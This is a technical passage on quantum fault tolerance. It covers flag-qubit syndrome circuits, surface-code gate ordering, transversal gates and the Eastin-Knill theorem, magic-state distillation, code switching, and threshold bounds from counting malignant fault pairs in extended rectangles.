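In check A of Steane's code, the flag starts in |+⟩ and acts as the control of two extra CNOTs on the syndrome ancilla. The order of the gates is:

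1. CNOT from qubit 4 to the syndrome ancilla.
2. CNOT from the flag to the syndrome ancilla.
3. CNOTs from qubits 5 and 6 to the syndrome ancilla.
4. CNOT from the flag to the syndrome ancilla again.
5. CNOT from qubit 7 to the syndrome ancilla.

Without a fault, the two flag gates cancel, so the check gives the same result as before and the flag stays in |+⟩. Suppose a phase flip occurs on the syndrome ancilla between the gates on qubits 5 and 6. Phase flips travel from target to control, so this one passes to qubit 6, then to the flag, then to qubit 7. The data now has the hook error Z6 Z7, and the flag is in |−⟩, so measuring the flag after a Hadamard gate gives 1 instead of 0.

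After a flag gives 1, the computer measures all six checks again, without flags. If there is only one fault, it has already happened, so these results are correct. They identify where the fault occurred, as the table below shows for phase flips.

| Phase-flip syndrome | Where the fault struck | Repair if the flag gave 1 | Repair if the flag gave 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | The flag itself | None | None |
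| 100 | Syndrome ancilla, between the first flag gate and qubit 5 | Z4 | Z4 |
| **001** | **Syndrome ancilla, between qubits 5 and 6** | **Z6 Z7** | **Z1** |
| 111 | Syndrome ancilla, between qubit 6 and the second flag gate | Z7 | Z7 |

Only the syndrome 001 leads to a different repair, because Z6 Z7 and Z1 share it and the flag distinguishes them. A failed CNOT on qubit 5 or 6 leads to one of the same four syndromes or to a single error that does not trigger the flag. A phase flip on the syndrome ancilla before the first flag gate or after the second also leaves the flag at 0, but it causes at most one data error.

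The same rule handles wrong syndromes. If every flag and check gives 0, the round ends. Otherwise, the computer stops, measures the six checks again without flags and repairs the data accordingly. Two extra qubits are enough for all six checks because the circuit measures and resets them after each one. However, the circuit needs two more CNOTs per check and can't measure checks in parallel, so the data qubits idle longer and collect more errors.

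In larger checks, one flag can show that a fault occurred but may not show where. In Steane's code, the other checks locate it. Prabhu and Reichardt wanted circuits that work for a check on any number of qubits and repair the spread directly from the flags. They use several flags, each coupled to the syndrome ancilla for a different part of the circuit. For a check on ten qubits, as the fault occurs later in the circuit, the pattern from three flags changes from 100 to 110, 111, 011 and then 001. The pattern narrows the fault's location to a pair of data gates. The decoder then applies the correction for a fault between those two gates, which leaves at most one data error.

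The sequence must also allow for a faulty flag measurement, which produces a pattern with a single 1 even though the data has no error. It therefore has only two patterns with a single 1, one at the beginning and one at the end, where the correction affects just one data qubit, so a false alarm causes at most one error.

The number of possible flag patterns doubles with each flag, so the number of ancillas grows only as the logarithm of w, the number of qubits in the check. Prabhu and Reichardt prove that ⌈log₂ w⌉ + 1 ancillas are always enough, whereas Shor's method uses w + 1. By their formula for the largest check a given number of ancillas can handle, six ancillas can check up to 50 qubits, for which Shor's method needs 51. If the hardware can measure and reset a qubit quickly, four ancillas suffice for a check of any size, although a 50-qubit check then takes 14 measurements. All these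 circuits tolerate only one fault. They also protect only against spreading, so the syndrome still has to be measured repeatedly.

### Gate order in the surface code

The surface code needs only one ancilla per check and no flags if the gate order makes hook errors run perpendicular to logical errors of the same type. Each check sits in the middle of a square with data qubits at its corners. Suppose that logical phase flips run from left to right across the grid and logical bit flips from top to bottom. The ancilla in a Z-type check spreads phase flips, so the last two data qubits it interacts with should lie one above the other. In an X-type check, the ancilla spreads bit flips, so the last two should lie side by side.

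| Step | Z-type check | X-type check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Top left | Top left |
| 2 | Bottom left | Top right |
| 3 | Top right | Bottom left |
| 4 | Bottom right | Bottom right |

This order also lets all the checks run at the same time, because no data qubit is in two gates at once, and where a Z-type and an X-type check share two data qubits, one check acts on both before the other does. If each check acted first on one of the shared qubits, the two ancillas would become entangled and their results would be random even without a fault.

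The order does not protect against wrong check results, so the circuit still repeats the checks, usually for about d rounds in a code of distance d. The decoder examines the changes between rounds instead of waiting for identical syndromes. A data error changes the results of nearby checks from then on, whereas a faulty measurement changes one result for one round. The decoder can mistake measurement faults for something else only if they recur at the same check over many rounds. Transversal gates reduce the number of rounds in some computations, as described in the next section.

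A safe order is easy to find on the square grid. It is harder to find on other layouts, such as the heavy-hexagon one described earlier, and researchers were still working on those in 2026.

### Choosing a method

Flags suit machines with few qubits, while machines with many qubits but slow measurements gain more from the one-round methods of Steane and Knill. In the table, w is the number of data qubits in a check, and the counts for encoded blocks exclude the qubits used to test those blocks.

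| Method | Extra qubits | Rounds before a repair | Suitable codes | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shor's cat states | w + 1 per check | At distance three, until two agree | Any stabilizer code | Small ancillas, and can tolerate several faults | Many gates on the data |
| Steane's encoded blocks | Two blocks for all the checks (14 qubits for Steane's code) | One, if ancilla errors are independent | CSS codes | Two gates per data qubit | Ancillas are hard to prepare |
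| Knill's teleportation | Two entangled blocks for all the checks (14 qubits for Steane's code) | One, if ancilla errors are independent | Any stabilizer code | One gate per data qubit, and leaves old errors behind | Needs the most demanding ancillas |
| Chao and Reichardt's flags | Two, reused for every check | One with flags, then one without if any result is 1 | Distance-three codes in which the syndrome distinguishes the flagged errors | Fewest qubits for Steane's code | Slow, and tolerates one fault |
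| Prabhu and Reichardt's flags | At most log₂ w, rounded up, plus one per check, or four with fast reset | Repeated, as with cat states | CSS codes with large checks | Few ancillas for large checks | Tolerates one fault |
| One ancilla with ordered gates | One per check | About d | Surface codes, and others in which a safe order exists | Simplest circuit, and all checks run together | Depends on the layout |

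## Gates that keep errors apart, and what they cannot do

A computer must change encoded data as well as protect it. The simplest safe way is a transversal gate, in which each physical operation touches at most one qubit of each block. Eastin and Knill (2008), in *Restrictions on Transversal Encoded Quantum Gate Sets*, define it by dividing the qubits into groups that each contain one qubit from every block, and allowing operations only within a group.

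### One fault in a transversal gate

An encoded CNOT between two blocks of Steane's code consists of seven ordinary CNOTs, one from each qubit of the control block to the matching qubit of the target block. They add the control block's string to the target block's, bit by bit and without carrying. The sum of two Hamming codewords is another codeword, so the target block stays in the code. A codeword with an odd number of 1s belongs to the encoded 1, and adding it switches the target's number of 1s between even and odd. The encoded target therefore flips exactly when the encoded control is 1.

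Suppose a bit flip hits qubit 5 of the control block just before the gate. The fifth CNOT copies it to qubit 5 of the target block, and the other six CNOTs act on other qubits. Both blocks then have the syndrome 101, and each decoder flips its own qubit 5 back. A phase flip on qubit 2 of the target block spreads to qubit 2 of the control block, leaving one phase flip in each block. If the fifth CNOT fails, it can damage both of its qubits, but they belong to different blocks. In every case, one fault leaves at most one error in each block.

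### Errors that cross between blocks

The gate still lets errors cross from block to block, so a block that already holds one error can receive another. Suppose the control block has a bit flip on qubit 5, and an earlier fault has left one on qubit 2 of the target block. Error correction could repair either block before the gate. After the gate, the target block has flips on qubits 2 and 5. Their columns add to 111, so the decoder flips qubit 7. The three flips form 0100101, a Hamming codeword with three 1s, so the encoded target has a bit flip.

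This failure took two faults, so the gate still follows the rule that a single fault must be harmless. Eastin and Knill note that transversal gates increase the number of places where a block's errors may have started, without increasing the number of errors needed to cause a failure.

Even gates that keep errors apart within a block can give each qubit more possible sources of error, which makes the block more likely to fail. Suppose each qubit has a small probability q of carrying a bit flip, so that a block fails with a probability of about 21q². After one CNOT from another block, each target qubit has two possible sources of error, and the block's failure probability rises to about 21 × (2q)², or 84q². After CNOTs from nine different blocks with no correction in between, it is about 21 × (10q)², a hundred times the original. Designers therefore run error correction between gates to remove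 a block's error before it interacts with another block.

Errors have to be corrected before a block fails, because a CNOT also copies encoded errors. If the control block's encoded value is already wrong, the gate passes that error to the target block, and all the checks in both blocks still come out even.

### Which gates have a transversal form

Steane's code has transversal versions of all the Clifford gates, the gates that turn any combination of bit flips and phase flips into another such combination. All of them can be built from the CNOT, the Hadamard gate H, and the gate S, which multiplies the |1⟩ part of a qubit by i.

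To perform S on the encoded qubit, the circuit applies the inverse gate, S†, to all seven qubits. Each 1 in a codeword contributes a factor of −i. The codewords of the encoded 0 have zero or four 1s, and (−i)⁴ = 1, so the encoded 0 is unchanged. The codewords of the encoded 1 have three or seven 1s, and both (−i)³ and (−i)⁷ equal i, so the encoded 1 gains a factor of i, as S requires.

Clifford gates are not enough for general quantum computing, and an ordinary computer can efficiently simulate a circuit that uses only Clifford gates and starts with every qubit in |0⟩. The usual addition is the T gate, which multiplies the |1⟩ part by e^(iπ/4), half the phase that S applies. Applying T to all seven qubits of Steane's code multiplies each codeword with four 1s by −1 and leaves 0000000 unchanged. The eight codewords in the encoded 0 then no longer all have the same sign, so the state is no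 longer in the code.

The larger 15-qubit quantum Reed-Muller code has a transversal T gate, which Steane's code lacks. The strings of its encoded 0 have zero or eight 1s and those of its encoded 1 have seven or fifteen, so applying T† to every qubit produces exactly an encoded T. But this code has no transversal Hadamard gate.

### The Eastin-Knill theorem

Eastin and Knill proved in a 2009 paper in *Physical Review Letters* that if a code can detect any error on any single physical component, its transversal gates cannot be universal, meaning they cannot approximate every encoded gate as closely as we like. Earlier proofs covered only stabilizer codes.

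Their proof uses the theory of continuous groups, but its steps can be followed without it:

1. Take a transversal gate that turns each physical qubit by a tiny angle, proportional to ε. Its effect is "no change", plus ε times a sum of terms that each alter one qubit. Terms that alter two qubits carry a factor of ε² and hardly matter.
2. A code that detects every single-qubit error gives such an error only two possible effects. It moves the state out of the code, where the checks reveal it, or it leaves the encoded data as it was. It cannot turn one encoded state into another.
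3. A valid encoded gate keeps the state inside the code. The parts of the sum that leave the code must therefore cancel, and whatever remains does nothing to the data. The tiny gate does nothing, and neither does a long sequence of tiny gates.
4. So if we can vary the physical rotations smoothly from one valid transversal gate to another, and every gate on the way is also valid, all of them have the same effect on the data. Gates with different effects must be isolated from one another.
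5. Rotation angles repeat after a full turn, so the possible settings fill only a bounded space, and only a finite number of isolated families fit in it.

A finite list of transversal gates cannot approximate an infinite range of gates. Combining them doesn't help, because a sequence of transversal gates is itself transversal and already on the list. In Steane's code, the list for one encoded qubit has 24 gates. S turns the qubit by 90 degrees about one axis and T turns it by 45 degrees about the same axis, so T lies midway between S and doing nothing, and no sequence of the 24 gates comes closer to T than those two. H and T, by contrast, can be combined to produce an unlimited number of different gates.

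*Understanding Quantum Information and Computation* (2025) explains that tiny differences between transversal gates look like errors on a few qubits, which the code detects. Detecting local errors therefore conflicts directly with making small transversal adjustments.

The Eastin-Knill theorem rules out universal transversal gate sets only under certain assumptions. Alexander (2025), in *A new approximate Eastin-Knill theorem*, relaxes one of them by allowing the decoder to fail occasionally. In one example, 100 three-level systems store one encoded qubit with a universal transversal gate set, and the code recovers from the loss of one system with an error probability of 0.005, which is too high for a long computation. *Universal transversal gates* (2024) derives an exact condition for such gate sets and shows that the ban does not extend to every error model, so a code that faces only restricted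 noise may avoid it.

Relabelling the qubits of a block, another apparent escape, spreads no errors by itself but can make a sequence of individually safe gates unsafe. Eastin and Knill give the example of the Bacon-Shor codes, whose encoded Hadamard gate includes a relabelling. In some sequences of Hadamard and CNOT gates, one physical gate failure can put two errors into a block, because a damaged qubit interacts with that block again at a new position. Such a sequence is safe only if the circuit checks for errors before it pairs the qubits in a new way.

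### Magic states

The standard way around the theorem uses measurement, which its proof excludes. The computer encodes the difficult part of the gate in an ancilla, tests the ancilla, and only then lets it interact with the data. For the T gate, the ancilla is the magic state (|0⟩ + e^(iπ/4)|1⟩)/√2.

Let the data qubit be a|0⟩ + b|1⟩. The circuit applies a CNOT from the data to the magic state and measures the magic state. If the result is 0, the data has become a|0⟩ + e^(iπ/4)b|1⟩, which is what T would have produced. If the result is 1, the phase is e^(−iπ/4) instead, and an S gate corrects it by adding a phase of e^(iπ/2). Both results are equally likely whatever a and b are, so the measurement gives no information about them.

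In the encoded version of this circuit, every qubit becomes a block. Steane's code has a transversal CNOT, measurement and S, so a single fault in these steps leaves at most one error in each block. A bad magic state could still introduce errors, but IBM Quantum explains that making magic states separately keeps preparation errors out of the computation, provided that the computer rejects bad copies.

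Codes usually need a further process, called distillation, to obtain good magic states. A circuit of Clifford gates takes in several noisy encoded magic states and measures all but one of the output blocks. If any result is 1, the process has failed and must start again. If all the results are 0, the remaining block holds a better magic state than the inputs.

The gain is easiest to calculate for S|+⟩, a simpler state that provides an S gate for codes that lack a convenient one. Its distillation circuit uses Steane's code to compare seven noisy copies. Bad copies spoil the output undetected only if their positions match a Hamming codeword with an odd number of 1s, and seven of these codewords have exactly three 1s. If each copy is bad with probability P, the output is therefore bad with probability of about 7P³. At P = 1/100, that is seven in a million. Feeding seven such outputs into a second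 round lowers the probability to about 2 in 10¹⁵ and uses at least 49 original copies. These figures assume perfect CNOTs.

For T, a common circuit turns 15 noisy states into one with an error that again scales as the cube of P, so two rounds use at least 225 states for each gate. IBM Quantum considers it unclear whether distillation would take up the vast majority of a machine's work, as is commonly claimed, because distillation can be optimized in many ways.

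### Switching between two codes

Steane's code lacks only the T gate, and the 15-qubit code lacks only the Hadamard gate. A computer can therefore keep the data in one code and move it to the other for the missing gate. *Universal Fault Tolerance with Non-Transversal Clifford Gates* (Anker and Marvian, 2025) describes the procedure and estimates the resources it requires.

To move from seven qubits to 15, the circuit prepares eight more qubits, a second Steane block entangled with one bare qubit. It then measures 14 checks on all 15 qubits. The computer uses 11 of the results to correct errors and applies known flips to set the other three to the values that the new code requires. To return to seven qubits, it measures the checks again, repairs the block and discards the eight extra qubits. The 11 checks can locate an error during the change, so the data stays protected throughout.

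Most of the overhead comes from preparing the eight extra qubits safely. Anker and Marvian estimate that this takes about 300 measurements and 425 two-qubit gates, on top of the correction that would happen anyway. At a fault rate of 1/1,000, a circuit with that many gates has at least one gate fault about one time in three, although many of these faults spoil only ancillas.

### Splitting a gate into pieces

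Some encoded gates that would spread errors too far if run all at once can be made safe by splitting them into pieces and correcting errors between the pieces. Yoder, Takagi and Chuang (2016) do this in *Universal fault-tolerant gates on concatenated stabilizer codes*. Their main example is the CCZ gate, which multiplies the state by −1 when three qubits are all 1. Together with the Hadamard gate, it forms a universal set.

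In Steane's code, the parity of qubits 1, 6 and 7 gives the encoded value, as the earlier example of a hook error showed. A circuit can apply a physical CCZ to every combination of one of these qubits from each of three blocks, using 27 gates. The state picks up a factor of −1 for each combination in which all three qubits are 1. The number of such combinations is odd exactly when all three parities are odd, so the circuit performs an encoded CCZ.

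This circuit is not transversal, because each of these qubits interacts with three qubits in each of the other blocks. If a bit flip hits qubit 6 of the first block, every later CCZ on that qubit acts wrongly and can leave phase flips on the gate's qubits in the other blocks. If those gates involve qubits 1, 6 and 7 of another block, the resulting error can be Z1 Z6 Z7, which is a phase flip on the encoded qubit.

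Yoder and colleagues therefore divide the 27 gates into four pieces, so that within a piece no qubit shares gates with more than two qubits of any other block. After each piece, the circuit measures the three Z-type checks in each block. The CCZ gates do not disturb these checks, which locate any bit flip so that the computer can repair it immediately. The computer also records which qubits had shared a gate with the flipped one. Phase flips do not spread through CCZ gates, so the computer can wait until the end to repair them.

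At that point a block may have phase flips on two qubits, more than Steane's code can normally correct. But the computer has a record of which two qubits are suspect. If they are qubits 6 and 7, the possible errors are none, Z6, Z7 and Z6 Z7, with the syndromes 000, 110, 111 and 001. These all differ, so the decoder can identify the error. Without the record, it would treat 001 as an error on qubit 1, as it does with a hook error. In general, a code of distance d can correct d−1 errors if their possible locations are known, about twice as many as it can correct otherwise.

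An improved version needs only 21 physical CCZ gates, two pieces and one correction in between. Yoder and colleagues compare it with a CCZ gate made from magic states, also on Steane's code:

| Resource for one encoded CCZ | Magic states | Pieces |
|---|---|---|
| CNOT gates | 312 | 162 |
| Physical CCZ gates | 22 | 21 |
| Ancillas | 132 | 72 |
| Time steps multiplied by active qubits | 1,518 | 771 |

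The comparison assumes that every ancilla passes its tests, which favours magic states because they lose more work when a test fails. It does not include logical error rates. The construction also protects against only one fault, but encoding each qubit of the code again in the same code raises that limit. With k levels of encoding, the gate tolerates up to 2^k − 1 faults.

The method has a further limit in Steane's code. Applying an encoded T gate to one block, with no helper qubits except those for error correction, requires an operation that couples two or more qubits of that block. If the last such operation fails, it can leave two errors at unknown positions, which the code cannot correct. Splitting the gate still leaves a last such operation. CCZ avoids the problem because each of its physical gates spans three separate blocks.

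### Flagging a gate that spreads errors

Anker and Marvian start from the 15-qubit code, which already has a transversal T, and make the Hadamard gate safe with flag qubits, ancillas that reveal where a fault has spread. Their Hadamard circuit contains 28 CNOTs between qubits of the same block and is roughly equivalent to decoding and re-encoding, so a single fault can easily spread. But because the circuit uses only Clifford gates, a computer can calculate how each fault would spread and undo the damage once the fault has been located.

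Each CNOT gets two flags for bit flips. A bit flip in the region they cover either changes at least one flag or has no effect on the data. Two more flags do the same for phase flips. With all four flags, each CNOT in the original circuit needs ten extra CNOTs.

One fault changes only a few flags, so the computer can measure the parities of groups of flags instead of each flag separately, just as the Hamming checks locate one flipped bit among seven without reading each bit. This saves ancillas, but each ancilla now interacts with many qubits and can spread errors itself, so the ancillas need flags of their own. The finished circuit uses 68 ancillas and 8,634 two-qubit gates, which is about 23 per cent of the ancillas and 20 times the gates estimated above for code switching.

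At a fault rate of 1/1,000, a circuit with 8,634 gates has between eight and nine faults on average, but the construction protects against only one. It can be useful only on much better hardware, or after more thorough optimization than Anker and Marvian's random search, which they describe as rudimentary. They tested the design by trying every single-qubit error in the flagged regions. A failed CNOT can damage two qubits, so this test does not cover every way that one gate can fail.

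### One round of checks per gate

Correcting errors between gates takes time as well as qubits, usually about d rounds of checks in a distance-d surface code. *Algorithmic Fault Tolerance for Fast Quantum Computing* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) shows that one round per gate can be enough if the gates are transversal and the decoder uses check results from the whole computation.

A computation only has to give the right measurement results, so the blocks don't have to be clean after every gate. At the end, the circuit measures every physical qubit of a block, and an ordinary computer calculates the checks from the measured bits. A faulty measurement of one qubit has the same effect as a bit flip on that qubit just before a perfect measurement, so these final checks are reliable without repetition. Transversal Clifford gates move errors from block to block by fixed rules, so the final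 checks also carry information about much earlier errors. Together with the single rounds of noisy checks between gates, they give the decoder enough information to correct the errors.

The decoder must then treat the linked blocks together, because an error in one block may have started in another. Take two blocks of a seven-bit repetition code, which corrects three bit flips. The control block has flips on bits 1 and 2, and the target block has flips on bits 5 and 6. After a transversal CNOT, four of the target block's seven bits are flipped (1, 2, 5 and 6), so a majority vote on that block alone gives the wrong value. A joint decoder also uses the flips on bits 1 and 2 of the control block. If those two flips happened before the gate and were copied, four faults explain the errors in both blocks. Any other explanation needs at least five, so the decoder chooses the right one.

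*Correlated decoding of logical algorithms with transversal gates* (2024) had already shown that joint decoding of this kind allows fewer rounds in circuits made only of Clifford gates. Magic states make the problem harder because the computer must decide whether to apply an S gate immediately after measuring one, while other blocks are still running and their final checks do not exist yet. Decoding with those checks may later flip the measurement result that the computer acted on.

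Zhou and colleagues solve this by reinterpreting the results. An encoded bit flip leaves the encoded |+⟩ state unchanged, so if a block began in that state, the decoder can assume that a flip occurred at the start. Following that flip through the circuit reverses the interpretation of certain measurement results, and the decoder can choose such flips so that the earlier decision stands. This is valid because any single result that depends on the uncertain start of a block is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Only combinations of results carry information, and the reinterpretation leaves those combinations unchanged.

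Their proof covers CSS codes in which each check involves a limited number of qubits and each qubit takes part in a limited number of checks. It shows that below some threshold the logical error rate falls exponentially with the distance. The other conditions are:

- the probability of any particular set of s errors is at most p^s, which allows some correlation between errors but not one cause that often damages many qubits;
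- the decoder finds the most likely error, and the classical computing is fast enough not to hold up the machine;
- the magic states arrive with little noise and with known check values;
- each qubit can affect only a limited number of positions in any other block.

For the surface code with all Clifford gates, that last number is two, because some gates couple pairs of qubits within a block. The proof then guarantees only that a logical error requires at least about d/4 faults, half the usual number. Zhou and colleagues think a finer analysis might recover the full distance.

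Their simulations gave better results than the guarantee. In one, a third encoded qubit measured the parity of two others eight times, with one round of checks per operation, and the estimated threshold was at least 0.85 per cent. In another, with a physical fault rate of 0.3 per cent, the logical error rate fell exponentially as the distance grew. Lattice surgery links surface-code blocks by measuring checks across their joined edges. With only one round of checks, its error rate rose with distance, because a single wrong check could corrupt the encoded result. The saving in rounds therefore depends on the transversal gates.

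The largest simulation was a two-stage distillation of S|+⟩ with 113 encoded qubits. At a physical fault rate of 0.1 per cent, its output agreed with the 7P³ formula. Zhou and colleagues chose S|+⟩ because an ordinary computer can simulate its circuit in full. They expect T states to behave the same way, but did not simulate them.

If the circuit runs four transversal gates and then one round of checks, each qubit goes through eight layers of CNOTs. With d rounds after every gate, the total would be 16d + 4 layers, or 404 at d = 25. The saving for a whole machine is likely to be smaller. The 2024 preprint suggested that the number of qubits multiplied by the running time would fall by "orders of magnitude", while the journal version, *Low-overhead transversal fault tolerance for universal quantum computation* (2025), puts the reduction at over one order of magnitude.

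Using fewer rounds of error correction makes decoding harder, because every transversal gate links another block to the decoding problem. *Fast correlated decoding of transversal logical algorithms* (2025) simplifies decoding by tracking only the combinations of encoded measurements whose values matter. Decoding each combination is then much like decoding a single stored encoded qubit, which standard surface-code decoders can handle. But *Bounded decoding complexity in transversal circuits with magic state injection* (2026) treats as an open question whether joint decoding will become a bottleneck in large machines.

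A designer can also limit the linking. Zhou and colleagues suggest inserting about d rounds of checks on the single output block of a distillation circuit, so that the decoder can handle the distillation and the main computation separately. They expect little overhead, because a two-level distillation circuit typically has hundreds of encoded qubits and only one of them needs the extra rounds.

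## Checking that a circuit contains single faults

A design is fault-tolerant only if every gadget in it contains its faults. A reader can check whether a design is fault-tolerant by testing each gadget separately, then examining each gate together with the corrections around it, and finally counting the combinations of faults that still cause a failure.

### Conditions on each gadget

*Quantum Accuracy Threshold for Concatenated Distance-3 Codes*, by Aliferis, Gottesman and Preskill, lists conditions for codes that correct one error. In the table, "errors" means errors in the data when it enters or leaves the gadget.

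| Gadget | Faults inside | Errors coming in | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | None | Any number | Some valid codeword |
| Correction | None | At most one | The right codeword, with no errors |
| Correction | One | None | At most one error |
| Correction | One | Any number | At most one error away from some codeword |
| Gate | None | At most one, counting all blocks together | At most one error in each block |
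| Gate | One | None | At most one error in each block |

The same counting rules apply to codes that correct t errors. A gate may leave each block with no more errors than the incoming errors plus the faults in the gate. A correction step may leave no more errors than the faults in that step, however many errors its input had, and it must preserve the encoded value whenever incoming errors and faults total at most t.

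The one-ancilla circuit for Steane's code fails the third condition, because one phase flip on the ancilla can leave Z6 Z7 in a clean block. The transversal CNOT meets both gate conditions. The limit on its incoming errors has to apply to the total across all blocks, because errors on different qubits of two blocks can both end up in the target block, as shown earlier.

The conditions on badly damaged input ensure that a correction returns the block to the code, or to within one error of it, even when the data is already lost. The damage is then a definite error on the encoded qubit, which a further layer of encoding can treat like a fault on a single physical qubit.

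### A gate and the corrections around it

Error correction normally follows every encoded gate. Aliferis and colleagues call the gate and the corrections after it a rectangle. For a code of distance three, a rectangle with one fault does not always work.

Suppose a fault at the end of one correction leaves a bit flip on qubit 3 of a Steane block. The block is then the control of an encoded CNOT, and a fault in that gate flips qubit 5. The next correction measures the syndrome 110, the sum of columns 011 and 101, and flips qubit 6. The three flips form 0010110, a Hamming codeword with three 1s, so they flip the encoded qubit. The rectangle failed with only one fault inside it because the other fault was in the correction before it.

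A code that corrects two errors has room for both the incoming error and the new one, so older proofs for such codes could treat rectangles separately. For distance three, Aliferis and colleagues enlarge the unit to include the corrections before the gate as well. This extended rectangle contains the leading corrections, the gate and the trailing corrections. One fault anywhere inside it is harmless, and the argument has only two cases:

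1. The leading corrections have no fault. Each then outputs a codeword. If earlier gadgets worked, that output is at most one error away from the right codeword, and since any other codeword is at least three errors away, it is the right one. The gate therefore starts with clean blocks. A fault in the gate leaves at most one error per block, which the trailing corrections remove. A fault in a trailing correction leaves at most one error in its block.
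2. One leading correction has the fault. It leaves at most one error, and any other block entering the gate is clean. Everything afterwards is free of faults, so the gate leaves at most one error per block and the trailing corrections remove it.

In both cases, each block leaves with the correct encoded value and at most one error, as the next gate requires. If every extended rectangle has at most one fault, the computation therefore gives the same distribution of results as a fault-free one.

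Neighbouring extended rectangles overlap, because the correction after one gate is also the correction before the next. If the earlier gate, the shared correction and the later gate each contain one fault, both rectangles contain two faults, because the shared fault is counted twice. Aliferis and colleagues count the earlier rectangle as failed only if it still contains two faults when the shared correction is left out of the count. Otherwise they count a single failure, at the later gate. Without this rule, a designer could not multiply the probabilities of separate failures when adding further layers of encoding.

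The proof also assumes that the ordinary computer that decodes the results makes no errors. If that computer is unreliable, one fault in the last step of reducing a measured block to a single bit can make the answer wrong. The quantum computer must run gates in parallel and replace used qubits with fresh ones.

### Counting the pairs that cause a failure

If any single fault in an extended rectangle is harmless, the rectangle can fail only if it contains at least two faults. Suppose each location fails independently with probability p, and let A be the number of pairs of locations in the largest extended rectangle. An encoded gate then fails with probability at most A × p², and a computation of L gates fails with probability at most L × A × p².

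Many pairs are harmless, so a careful count includes only those that can cause a logical error, which Aliferis and colleagues call malignant. To test a pair, a program places faults at its two locations and tries every combination of bit flips and phase flips that the faults could cause, together with every error that could enter the rectangle. The pair is benign if no combination leaves more than one bit flip or more than one phase flip in any output block. Pairs wholly inside one leading correction are automatically benign, because any damage they do counts against the previous gate.

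Spedalieri and Roychowdhury (2008), in *Latency in local, two-dimensional, fault-tolerant quantum computing*, made this count for a machine whose qubits sit on a flat grid and interact only with their neighbours. They used the nine-qubit Bacon-Shor code, with the data qubits spread over a 7 × 7 array. The spare sites hold ancillas and provide paths for moving qubits with SWAP gates, which exchange the states of two neighbours.

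The extended rectangle of their encoded CNOT has 791 locations and therefore 312,445 pairs, of which 75,880 (about 24 per cent) are malignant. About 59 per cent of the malignant pairs include at least one SWAP gate. The layout makes these gates necessary, and a machine where any two qubits could interact would not need them.

Three faults can also cause a failure when no two of them form a malignant pair. The 791 locations form about 82 million triples, and Spedalieri and Roychowdhury assume that all of them are fatal. Below the threshold, this assumption raises A only slightly, from 75,880 to 76,948. Encoding helps as long as 76,948 × p² is less than p, so the threshold is at least 1/76,948, or about 1.3 in 100,000. Counting every pair as fatal would have lowered that bound to about 0.3 in 100,000.

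A designer can reduce the failure rate further by encoding each qubit of the code again in the same code, and repeating this. The failure rate at one level then replaces p at the next. The second column of the table shows three applications of the rule, starting from p = 1/1,000,000.

| Level of encoding | All single faults contained | Single faults add 1.6 × p | Single faults add 0.016 × p |
|---|---|---|---|
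| None | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| One | 7.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Two | 4.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Three | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 5.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹ |

If each single fault is contained, a computation of a million encoded gates fails with probability at most 0.077 with one level of encoding and at most 0.0005 with two.

The third column adds a term for faults that cause a logical error on their own. Its weight, 1.6, is the figure found earlier for logical phase flips in one round of checks with bare ancillas. That figure is for Steane's code, so the column illustrates the effect but doesn't describe a real machine. With this term, each level makes the encoded gate worse, and after three levels it fails about five times as often as an unencoded one. By then each encoded qubit occupies 49³ = 117,649 sites, and an encoded CNOT takes 16³ = 4,096 time steps.

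Better hardware doesn't fix this design, because at very small p the pairs of faults hardly matter and each level still multiplies the failure rate by 1.6. If the weight of the uncontained faults is c, encoding can help only if c is below one and p is below (1 − c)/A. Even at c = 0.5, a level of encoding at best halves the failure rate, whereas a fully contained design changes it from p to Ap².

### Reading a threshold figure

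The 2005 bound of Aliferis and colleagues is 2.73 in 100,000, about twice that of Spedalieri and Roychowdhury, but it applies to a machine in which distant qubits can interact directly. Spedalieri and Roychowdhury's bound, which is for qubits on a grid, rises from 1.3 to 2.02 in 100,000 if an idle qubit fails only a tenth as often as a gate. With Steane's seven-qubit code on a similar grid, the same change raises the bound from 1.1 to 1.85 in 100,000.

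These numbers are far below the 0.1 to 1 per cent that Spencer and colleagues give for the surface code, and about four to 90 times lower than the error rates of today's qubits. Part of the difference comes from the codes, and part comes from the numbers being rigorous bounds. A rigorous bound guarantees that encoding works below it, but encoding may also work above it. The proofs also assume the worst at every faulty location. A pair counts as malignant if even one of its possible combinations of errors is fatal, although in a machine with random errors most combinations may be harmless. Aliferis and colleagues cite simulations by Knill that point to a threshold of about three per cent, more than a thousand times their own bound.

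Cross, DiVincenzo and Terhal (2009), in *A Comparative Code Study for Quantum Fault Tolerance*, keep the extended rectangle but simulate random errors in it instead of counting malignant sets, and they put statistical error bars on the result. They report the pseudo-threshold, the physical fault rate at which one level of encoding breaks even. This number is more useful to a designer who plans to encode once in one code and then continue in another, but it does not show that further levels would help.

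Two thresholds are therefore comparable only if they assume the same noise and layout, and both come from proofs or both from simulations. Cross and colleagues wrote their study partly because published thresholds for different codes came from different methods. They assumed that any two qubits can interact, and found that the Bacon-Shor codes and the 23-qubit Golay code performed best.

### Strict and weak fault tolerance

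Strict fault tolerance means that no set of t or fewer faults can cause a logical error. Cross and colleagues argue that this is not always worth the overhead. Full testing of the ancilla blocks in Steane's method needs a number of locations that grows as the product of the block size, the check weight and t. They suggest that fewer rounds of testing may be enough if the small sets of faults that testing misses and that cause a logical error have a low total probability.

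The last column of the table above shows when this trade-off is worthwhile. If tests catch 99 per cent of the uncontained faults, their weight falls from 1.6 to 0.016. The remaining single faults then raise the failure rate by only about a fifth at one level of encoding, but they make it nearly five times as high at two levels and about 2,200 times as high at three. Each level lowers the effective fault rate, and single faults matter more as that rate falls. Weak containment is therefore reasonable in the lowest layer of a design, where faults are still common, but it greatly raises the failure rate in the layers above.

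Cross and colleagues propose a two-layer design like this, with a different code in each layer. A bottom code with a high threshold reduces a fault rate of one in 10,000 to about one in 10 million. The top code then has to reduce this rate to one in 10¹⁵, which requires it to correct four errors and have a threshold of about one in 100,000.

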